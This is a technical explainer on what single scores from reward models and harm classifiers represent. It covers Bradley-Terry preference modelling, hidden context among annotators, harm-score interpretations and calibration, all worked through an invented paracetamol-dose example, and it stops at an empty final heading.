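# What a Single Score from a Reward Model or Harm Classifier Represents

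## How reward models and harm classifiers produce one number

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. A harm classifier takes in a text, such as a user's message or an assistant's reply, and outputs a number for how harmful the text is under some written definition. Developers usually make both from large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, and both usually produce a single number, the score. People then treat the score as a verdict such as "good" or "harmful", often by checking whether it passes a set level, the threshold.

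Reward models and harm classifiers both stand in for something slower or harder to get. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as a proxy for what a system's designer wants. The designer often has only guidelines in words, but reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error, needs a number it can try to increase. A harm classifier stands in for a human moderator who applies written rules about what content counts as harmful.

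In this invented example, a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult. Answer A gives the facts about dose and explains how to get emergency help after an overdose, even if the person feels well. Answer B is a refusal. A reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 0.6, and a harm classifier scores answer A at 0.62. Real systems produce their scores by the steps below.

### From the text to a reward score

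Software first splits the prompt and the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, processes the result and adds it to that token's vector. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two publicly available reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

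In an ordinary language model, a last matrix converts the vector at the final position into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values become the probabilities of the next token. A reward model has the same body and a different ending. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the standard recipe: keep the pretrained language model, take its internal state at the last token, and replace the vocabulary matrix with a small layer that outputs one value. In symbols:

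r = w·h + b

Here h is the internal state at the final token, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds the products. Engineers call this layer a linear head.

Suppose h had three entries instead of thousands, with w = (1.0, 0.8, 0.5) and b = 0.1. If answer A produces h = (1.4, −0.5, 2.0), its score is 1.4 − 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. If answer B produces h = (0.2, 1.0, −1.0), its score is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The entries of h need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as accuracy or politeness.

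In these models, each position can use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole response. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the last position's state, h, as a summary. The head computes the score from h alone, so the correct dose, the emergency advice, the tone and the length of answer A can affect the score only through their effect on h.

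The weights in w have no meaning at first. Each reward model in *CRISP* (2026) began as a language model with a randomly initialised head, and the head and body were then trained together. *CRISP* also describes the resulting score as unbounded, so it has no fixed range such as 0 to 10. The scale can differ greatly between models. On pairs of responses that test safety, Nadaf found that the preferred and rejected responses scored about 9.4 points apart on Skywork and about 0.10 apart on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. The 1.5-point gap between answers A and B would be modest on Skywork and very large on ArmoRM.

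A reward model is trained on comparisons. Each example consists of a prompt, a response that someone chose and a response that they rejected. Training adjusts the model's weights to push the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The model learns its scores from many thousands of these comparisons, and no example specifies a score, such as 2.1, for a response.

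Some reward models don't use a plain linear head. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports the worst results with a single linear layer and the best with a two-layer head. *You Only Judge Once* also uses two layers. ArmoRM's head has 19 outputs, one per objective, and another component weights them according to the prompt. Nadaf points out that such a model has no single reward direction in the simple sense, meaning no one vector w that turns the final state into the score.

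Some reward models have no separate head. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models with a linear layer from generative models, which commonly use the probability of a preference label as the score, and from implicit models. An implicit reward model compares the language model under training with a fixed reference copy, usually the version from which training began. The score is β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model under training assigns to response y given prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference copy assigns to the same response, and β is a fixed positive constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable.

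These choices can change which answers score higher. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained linear-head and implicit reward models from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit models held up less well when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers' explanation is that training changes a linear-head score mainly through the internal representation of a response, and an implicit score more through its exact words. Two reward models with identical training data could therefore disagree about a reworded answer A.

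### How a harm classifier arrives at its figure

Harm classifiers learn from labels attached to single texts, so their training data do contain a target for each example. For *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), an in-house red team at Meta, specialists in provoking unsafe behaviour from AI systems, labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs as safe or unsafe and by category. Only 96 of the responses fell under suicide and self-harm, the category nearest to the paracetamol question. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) used mostly synthetic texts, had three people rate each text and took the majority vote as the label. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of language models instead of human raters to score each response from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and trained its filter on the average.

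A harm classifier can be built much like a reward model, by attaching a classification head to a language model. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes an OpenAI moderation model that replaces the output layer of a small language model with eight heads, one for each category of harm. Its developers found less interference between categories with separate heads than with a single network with eight outputs. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses the simplest head of this type in 55 small detectors, each trained on the internal states of chat models to detect a different kind of harm. Every detector computes σ(w·x + b), where x is an internal state and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0.49 becomes 0.62, the figure for answer A.

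Llama Guard classifies by generating text like any language model, without an extra head. Its input consists of the content rules, the conversation and an instruction to classify either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The model first generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, then lists codes for the categories violated. Inan and colleagues take the score from the probability of that first word. The model card for a later version, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the same method.

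The score depends on the rules because they are part of the input. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to work this way by deleting the violated category from the rules in some examples and changing the label to "safe". Answer A could therefore score high with the self-harm rule present and low without it. The score also depends on how the rule is worded. Llama Guard's self-harm rule covers information on methods of self-harm. It also classes a reply to someone who expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves as inappropriate, however supportive, unless it links to health resources. Whether answer A breaks the rule therefore depends partly on what the classifier's training leads it to infer about the person who asked the question.

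ShieldGemma works with "Yes" and "No", the possible answers to a question about whether a text violates a given rule. The score is:

(e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token, and the developer sets the constants T and α. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings used for the team's published results, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.558 and "No" 0.342 for answer A, with the other 0.1 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.558/0.9 = 0.62. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the score to just under 0.60, and raising T to 2 with α still at 0 lowers it to 0.56. A system that blocks at 0.6 would therefore block answer A under the published settings but allow it under either alternative, even though the network is the same.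 Calibration is the degree to which scores like these match the observed frequency of harm.

The "Yes" score is similar to the linear head's score. In a plain language model of the kind Razin and colleagues describe, the value for each token is the dot product of h with that token's row in the vocabulary matrix. With T = 1 and α = 0, the ShieldGemma formula then reduces to σ((u_Yes − u_No)·h), where u_Yes and u_No are the rows for "Yes" and "No". This is a weighted sum of the final internal state, which σ maps to a number between 0 and 1.

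*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) objects that training a model to predict one verdict word concentrates all the supervision on a single target, so a classifier can succeed using only the most telling fragments of a text. For answer A, those would probably be the name of a drug and a number of grams.

Most content rules cover several kinds of harm, and a common way to reduce their separate scores to one is to take the highest. The ShieldGemma Team did this across its harm types, and Inan and colleagues did it for the moderation services they compared with Llama Guard. *AERIC* (2026) ran ShieldGemma under four separate rules, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and kept the largest probability. If answer A scored 0.62 for dangerous content and 0.02 or less on the rest, its overall score would be 0.62, the same as for a text that scored 0.62 on all four.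 Adding a category can raise the maximum but never lower it, so two services with different lists may report different overall scores for the same text even if they agree on every category they share.

Some classifiers work differently. *FlexGuard* (2026) has the language model write a numeric risk score as part of its text. Other systems run while the response is still being generated. The streaming version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each new token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability of "unsafe" at every token, and a separate rule stops the response when that probability passes a high threshold at one token or a lower threshold at two tokens in a row. Some deployments discard the score. The Mozilla.ai documentation page *llama guard* describes a wrapper that checks whether the output contains the word "unsafe" and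 leaves the score field empty.

### Ranking, blocking and training

A developer can use a score to rank responses. The assistant drafts several answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so answer A would rank above answer B whether they scored 2.1 and 0.6 or 210 and 60.

Ranking texts is not enough to decide which to block or flag, so someone has to choose a threshold. Answer A, which the harm classifier scores at 0.62, is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but reaches the user at 0.7. Fatehkia and colleagues argue for graded scores for this reason, since a public service may need a stricter threshold than an internal tool. The person who relies on the verdict may not know the threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, note that OpenAI's moderation service returns a score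 from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, but that OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that turns the score into the flag. A verdict can also lead to actions other than blocking or allowing a text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests automatic blocking for a high-confidence case of cyber-abuse, and human review for a less certain case of regulated advice, a category that might well include a question about drug doses.

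The remaining use of the score is to train another language model. That model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Zang and colleagues state the goal as maximising the expected reward score of the trained model's responses. With scores of 2.1 for answer A and 0.6 for answer B, training would make the assistant more likely to give informative answers with emergency advice and less likely to refuse, presumably on other medical questions as well.

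Researchers can also use a harm score to steer a model. Saglam and Kalogerias kept the language model's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the vectors that represent the prompt until the response's highest category score fell below 0.1. Answer A, at 0.62, would need rewriting by that standard.

In all of these uses, a person or a program acts on the number. But what matters to the user seems to be the answer itself, including whether the dose is right, whether the emergency advice would get someone to hospital in time, and whether the same facts could help a person who is planning an overdose. People ordinarily cite such things as reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against an action. Does a score of 2.1 or 0.62 give anyone a reason to do anything, or does it only reflect features of the answer that do?

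## What a reward score says about preferences

Whether a score of 2.1 gives anyone a reason to act depends partly on what the score represents. For reward models that learn from comparisons, most of the answer lies in the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. In reward modelling the responses take the place of the teams, and an annotator's choice between two responses takes the place of a match. For answers A and B to the paracetamol question, with scores r_A and r_B, the formula is:

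P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scores of 2.1 and 0.6 differ by 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 82% of the time, which is odds of about 4.5 to 1.

The loss for each comparison in the training data is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If response A scores 1.5 higher than response B, the loss is 0.20 when the annotator chose A and 1.70 when the annotator chose B. If 82 out of 100 annotators chose A, the average loss is 0.47. A gap of 0.5 would raise the average to 0.56. A gap of 3 would raise it to 0.59, because the loss on each of the 18 choices of B would be much larger. The average is lowest when the gap equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who chose A. So the gap between two scores estimates the log-odds that an annotator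 will choose one response over the other.

Developers almost never have 100 choices between the same two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena in which people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. In typical reward-model data, each response is compared only once, with one other response. The network can estimate a figure like 82% only by treating similar pairs alike, such as other medical questions where one answer was informative and the other was a refusal. The paper proves that the estimated gaps approach the true ones given enough comparisons and a smooth enough underlying reward, but the proof assumes that each response has a true reward.

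### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If a developer adds 100 to both scores, answer A gets 102.1 and answer B gets 100.6, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss doesn't change. The developer could add a different constant for each prompt, and the model would fit the training data equally well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device.

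A score of 2.1 on its own therefore means nothing as far as the training objective is concerned. If the same reward model gives 3.4 to a limerick that another user asked for, the limerick isn't necessarily the better response, since an equally well-fitting model could give it −50. The comparisons do constrain the size of the gap between two responses to the same prompt, because doubling both scores would widen the gap from 1.5 to 3 and raise the predicted share to 95%.

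A real network still has to produce some offset for each prompt, and the offset may or may not carry information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings of single responses. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in the human ratings. Much of the difference between scores in this dataset therefore seems to come from the prompt and not to reflect how people rated the responses.

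On an older dataset, HelpSteer, the offsets were useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Those responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then removed the offsets by subtracting from each score the average score of other sampled responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the rankings within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained on pairs, with a loss that doesn't constrain the offsets. Presumably the offsets are informative because one network scores every prompt with the same weights, and some features that mark a good answer to one question also mark a good answer to another.

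That finding may not hold for other models or data. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from and who rated them, so some of the shift may reflect real differences in quality. Still, a developer who had set the threshold at 2.1 on the older data would not have known what share of the newer responses it would keep.

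Developers can supply the missing information during training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models whose average score for each prompt had to match the average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by otherwise identical models without that requirement, although the models without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the offsets relative to each other. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, the responses in these pairs differ more in value than responses to the same prompt, so annotators make fewer mistakes. However, it is less clear what a preference between responses to unrelated prompts would mean, such as preferring an answer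 about overdoses to a limerick.

### Choice, strength, quality and value

The formula directly supports reading the gap between 2.1 and 0.6 only as a forecast of what annotators will choose. People also read it in at least three other ways: as a measure of how strongly annotators prefer their choice, of how good the answers are, and of what is valuable.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the calibration of reward models' forecasts on RewardBench 2, a public test with four candidate responses per prompt. They converted the four scores into probabilities by dividing each e^r by the sum of all four, grouped the forecasts by size, and compared each group's average forecast with how often the benchmark marked those responses as best. Models with good calibration tended to be accurate too, but not always. This link was strongest for prompts about safety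 and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Because the benchmark determines which response is best, a model could do well on this test and still be wrong about how many people would choose one response over another.

The formula also gives odd results for the gaps that Nadaf measured on safety pairs. Skywork's gap of 9.4 points would imply that 99.99% of annotators agree. ArmoRM's gap of 0.10 would imply 52%, but ArmoRM was trained on ratings of single responses, so its gaps are not log-odds and the 52% is meaningless.

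The size of the gap between two scores depends on how much annotators disagree and on what the developer assumes about that disagreement, so a large gap does not necessarily mean a strong preference. Sun and colleagues set out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal. On this account, the 18% who choose B are people whose bias for B exceeds their bias for A by more than 1.5. If the difference had a standard normal distribution instead, a gap of 1.5 would mean that 93% choose A, and a gap of only about 0.9 would produce the 82% majority.

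A large score gap can come from a weak preference that nearly all annotators share. If a copy of answer A had one misspelt word, perhaps 99% of annotators would choose the clean version, though hardly any of them would care much. The gap that fits a 99% majority is 4.6, three times the gap between the informative answer and the refusal. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the two responses differ in quality. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for generated images, adds that the loss can keep enlarging a gap after the order is already right. If every annotator chose A, no finite gap would minimise the loss. Jin and colleagues instead had annotators rate each image in half-point steps from 1 to 5, and trained the model to make the gap between two scores match the gap between the ratings. This captures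 the strength of a preference directly, if annotators use the rating scale in the same way.

Even when annotators strongly and unanimously prefer one answer, they can be wrong about its quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements people make under instructions, in a culture and often under time pressure, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. An annotator who doesn't know the dangerous dose of paracetamol can judge whether answer A sounds competent but not whether it is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the formula has no category for ties. Two answers get a score gap of zero whether they are equally good or annotators are evenly split between them, with strong preferences on each side.

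*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the philosophical argument that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. One annotator may choose answer A because it states the dose plainly. Another may dislike that but choose A anyway for its emergency advice. The data record the same choice for both annotators, so a reward model trained on that data learns only that A was preferred twice.

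### When annotators differ for reasons the model cannot see

An annotator's choice often depends on facts that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such facts hidden context. They prove that when hidden context affects choices, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

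Suppose there is also an answer C, a refusal that lectures the user. Of the annotators, 60% rank A over B over C, because they want the facts. The other 40% rank B over C over A, because they think that an assistant should never state a dangerous dose. The shares of annotators who choose the response in each row over the one in each column are:

| | over A | over B | over C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
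| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Answer B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering that response's score would reduce the loss further. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores are in the same order as the actual average win rates.

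The best-fitting scores in this case put B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that 42% of annotators will choose A over B, but 60% do. The score is inaccurate here even as a forecast of choice, because no three numbers can reproduce all three percentages in the table. The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would score 0.41 above B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as a limitation that a response gets the same reward whatever the alternatives, although the alternatives seen during training help determine that reward.

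Some people would defend B as the fairer compromise, since it is nobody's last choice while A is the last choice of 40%, so B's higher score isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer would be wrong to conclude from the score that most people prefer B. The theorem is also an idealisation. When each response is compared only once, the averaging has to happen across similar responses to similar prompts, and the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

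Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on an artificial problem. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself, and from 0.8 upwards a hidden coin flip made the value either double the number or zero. The average value was still the number itself, so it kept rising past 0.8. The average win rate dropped at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45, because half the time the options from 0.8 upwards lost to every option below 0.8. The learned scores followed the win rate.

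Win rates can hide how much is at stake for a minority. In an example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but answers that mention the grant still lose four out of five comparisons. If the poorer students gained only 3 units, the average would be a loss of 0.2, but the comparisons would look the same. Another of the paper's theorems builds on this idea to show that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit, however much data it has.

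If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned order matches the order of average benefit. In theory, numerical ratings work better than comparisons, because a model fitted to ratings by least squares converges on the average. That gives full weight to the students who need the grant, but also to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous.

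The Borda count also gives annotators a motive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer answer A claimed to rank A over C over B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A's would stay at 0.6, putting it first. Paid annotators may have little interest in doing this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

Hidden context can also come from the question annotators were answering, even if the annotators themselves don't differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested three reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for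 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both halves. The input to this last model didn't indicate which question the annotators had been answering, so its score mixes helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Cycles and values that resist ranking

Each group of annotators in the table has a consistent ranking, but consistent rankings can combine into majority preferences that run in a circle, which a single scale represents even less well. Suppose one third of annotators rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can make r_A greater than r_B, r_B greater than r_C and r_C greater than r_A. Each answer's average win rate is 0.5, so a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss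 gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. Sun and colleagues cite Munos and others (2023), who pointed out this limitation and noted that maximising the resulting score can differ from producing responses that people prefer.

One person's preferences can also form a cycle if they judge one comparison by accuracy, the next by tone and another by risk. If cycles are rare, a single scale loses little information, and differences between groups are the larger problem.

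A person may also be unable to rank two responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a utility function with one number per option assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. But a person might have no common scale for weighing respect for an adult who wants to know a fact against protection for someone who may be in danger. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option. For example, an annotator might be unable to say whether response A or response B is better. The annotator prefers A+, which is A with a second emergency number added, to A, but still can't rank A+ against B. If the annotator had been indifferent between A and B, they would have to prefer A+ to B. So the annotator wasn't indifferent, and no single set of scores can describe their attitudes.

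Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers, or with ranges. With one number for information and another for protection, A could be (3, 1), A+ (3.2, 1) and B (1, 3). A+ scores higher than A for information and the same for protection, while neither A nor A+ scores higher than B on both. Some reward systems do score criteria separately, but the one described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses weights to combine the scores into one number at the end.

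An assistant has to send the user something, and even silence is a choice. This usual defense of ranking responses is a good argument for having some way to decide, but a much weaker argument that the score shows which answer is better, because people regularly choose between things they can't rank, and a coin flip would also produce a decision. Annotators in a forced-choice task have to pick a response too, and the reward model learns from the pick as if it expressed a preference. An assistant also has options that a ranking leaves out, such as asking the user why they want to know.

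Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to put their values on a common scale, which seems about right. Most people would accept a single score for comparing two summaries of a news article. For the paracetamol question, some would accept one, and others would think the assistant's developers should settle the trade-off openly.

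### Scores as distributions

Some researchers have responded to hidden differences by training reward models to output a distribution of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each response an average μ and a spread s, and the predicted share that prefers A is:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 98% will choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 70%. The same difference in averages can therefore occur with near-unanimity or wide disagreement. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a more general model of this kind. Sun and colleagues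 derive the Bradley-Terry model by giving every annotator bias the same shape and scale, which amounts to assuming that all responses are equally controversial.

The spreads reflect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed r², the share of the total variation in value explained by differences between responses; hidden context accounts for the rest. For the version with averages and spreads, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and only 0.53 on the two combined. The model had no labels showing which of the combined comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness.

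A developer can then avoid controversial responses by ranking them on the low end of each distribution, the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. For the version with evenly spaced values, this cut the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful response ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary model ranked the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreaks and had 68.2% accuracy on helpfulness, so the distribution reduced harmful choices only when the developer ranked on its low end, and its accuracy was two points lower. Ranking this way would also count against answer A, which 40% of the annotators in the table rank last.

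These models may show that people disagree about answer A without showing who disagrees or why. The formula also treats the values of A and B as independent, although the people who most dislike A may be the same people who most like B. The theorem about average benefit still holds, so a spread estimated from comparisons can't measure how much the Pell Grant matters to the students who need it.

A distribution of scores can describe a model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. The model in *Z-Reward* assigns a probability to each possible rating of an image, but its training data usually contain one rating per image. Jin and colleagues say that the distribution expresses the model's uncertainty between neighbouring ratings, not an observed spread of annotators' ratings. Two models could output the same distribution for answer A, with one representing disagreement among annotators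 and the other representing the model's uncertainty about how an annotator would rate the answer.

Other methods try to keep track of the groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, found that averaging over different users gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups, and made the reward depend on a hidden variable inferred for each user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for solutions that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Thies and colleagues describe a method by Halpern and others (2025), who train a set of reward functions so that the share of functions that favour a response matches the share of annotators who do. If 60% of the functions ranked A over B over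 C and 40% ranked B over C over A, the set would reproduce every percentage in the table. A set with a third of the functions for each ranking could represent the circular preferences. The developer would still have to choose a rule for combining the functions to pick one answer for the user. In the 60/40 example, a majority vote would pick A, while the average win rate would pick B.

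## What a harm score says about risk

People read a harm score of 0.62 in at least four ways: as the probability that a rater would label the text harmful, as the share of raters who would, as the severity of the harm, or as the model's confidence in its classification. Harm classifiers learn from labels on single texts and usually report a number between 0 and 1, so a harm score looks easier to interpret than a reward score of 2.1, which means nothing without another score to compare it with.

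The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose all raters would give a text the same label, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.62 to that label being "harmful". One rater's label would remove the uncertainty. Now suppose 62 out of 100 raters would call a text harmful. The probability that the next rater calls it harmful is again 0.62, but two raters picked at random would disagree about 47% of the time, and asking more raters would only confirm the split.

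A classifier could plausibly give 0.62 to each of these three invented texts:

| Text | Raters who would call it harmful | Severity | Why the score might be 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You absolute melt", a mild British insult | 98% | Slight | The classifier has rarely met the slang and is unsure |
| "I know which train you take home" | 62% | Serious if the writer means it as a threat | The classifier predicts the split among raters correctly |
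| "How long does water take to get from the treatment plant to people's taps?" | 26% | Catastrophic if the person asking plans to poison the supply | The classifier learned from ratings of how bad the worst case would be |

A moderator who read 0.62 as the share of raters would be right about the train message but wrong about the other two, while one who read it as severity would treat the insult as fairly serious.

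Risk in the ordinary sense combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and none of the four readings is risk in that sense. Suppose one in a million people who ask the water question is planning an attack that would injure 10,000 people. The expected number of injuries per question is then 0.01. A classifier can't learn either figure from its labels, which record whether a text breaks a written rule, not what happened afterwards. Similarly, the score of 0.62 for answer A, the reply about paracetamol doses, doesn't include how many of the people who ask are in danger, or how many of them the emergency advice would save.

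### What different systems mean by the number

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the comment-moderation service Perspective, has described the service's toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, which fits the first two readings. The scores from OpenAI's moderation service are harder to match to a reading. Saglam and Kalogerias chose 0.1 as their target because developers had found anything higher worth acting on. If those scores were probabilities of harm, developers would be acting on some texts that were almost 90% likely to be harmless. That might be sensible for grave harms, but it is very different from treating 0.5 as the natural dividing line.

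Most open guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chat assistant's inputs and outputs for harm, use the probability of a verdict word such as "unsafe" or "Yes" as their score. Training pushes this probability towards the labels, so its meaning depends on how the developers made the labels. ShieldGemma's labels are majority votes among three raters. If 62% of raters would call the train message harmful, a majority of three would do so about 68% of the time. For the water question, which 26% of raters would call harmful, the chance of a majority is about 17%. A classifier that predicted these labels perfectly would therefore understate how much people disagree.

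LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, masks some of the words in a text and estimates how probable those words are if the text is unsafe and if it is safe. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A result of 0.62 means that the model estimates the masked words to be about 1.6 times as probable if the text is unsafe as if it is safe. The conversion is based on safe and unsafe texts being equally common, so it overstates the probability of harm on a service where few texts are harmful.

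In *FlexGuard*, calling the 0–100 risk score "calibrated" means that it rises with severity. A score of 62 puts a text in the fourth of five severity tiers, but doesn't give the probability of any outcome. The filters that Fatehkia and colleagues trained also score texts by degree, but their higher scores mean safer texts.

### Calibration

If a harm score is a probability, about 62% of the texts that score about 0.62 should be labeled "harmful". A classifier that passes this test at every score is perfectly calibrated.

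Researchers usually summarise departures from it as expected calibration error, or ECE. They first convert each score into a verdict and a confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.62 gives the verdict "harmful" with confidence 0.62, and a score of 0.10 gives the verdict "harmless" with confidence 0.90. They then sort the verdicts into groups by confidence and calculate:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

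Here n_b is the number of texts in group b, N is the total number, acc(b) is the share of correct verdicts in the group, and conf(b) is the group's average confidence. For 100 invented texts, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap | Gap × share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
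| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 86% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.10. This classifier is overconfident, since its average confidence is 85% and only 75% of its verdicts are correct.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If half the texts in a test are harmful, a program that gives every text 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Calibration is also an average over texts that share a score. Raters would call texts like the insult, the train message and the water question harmful 98%, 62% and 26% of the time. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average is 62%, so a score of 0.62 for every text would be perfectly calibrated but accurate only for texts like the train message.

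### Measurements from 2026

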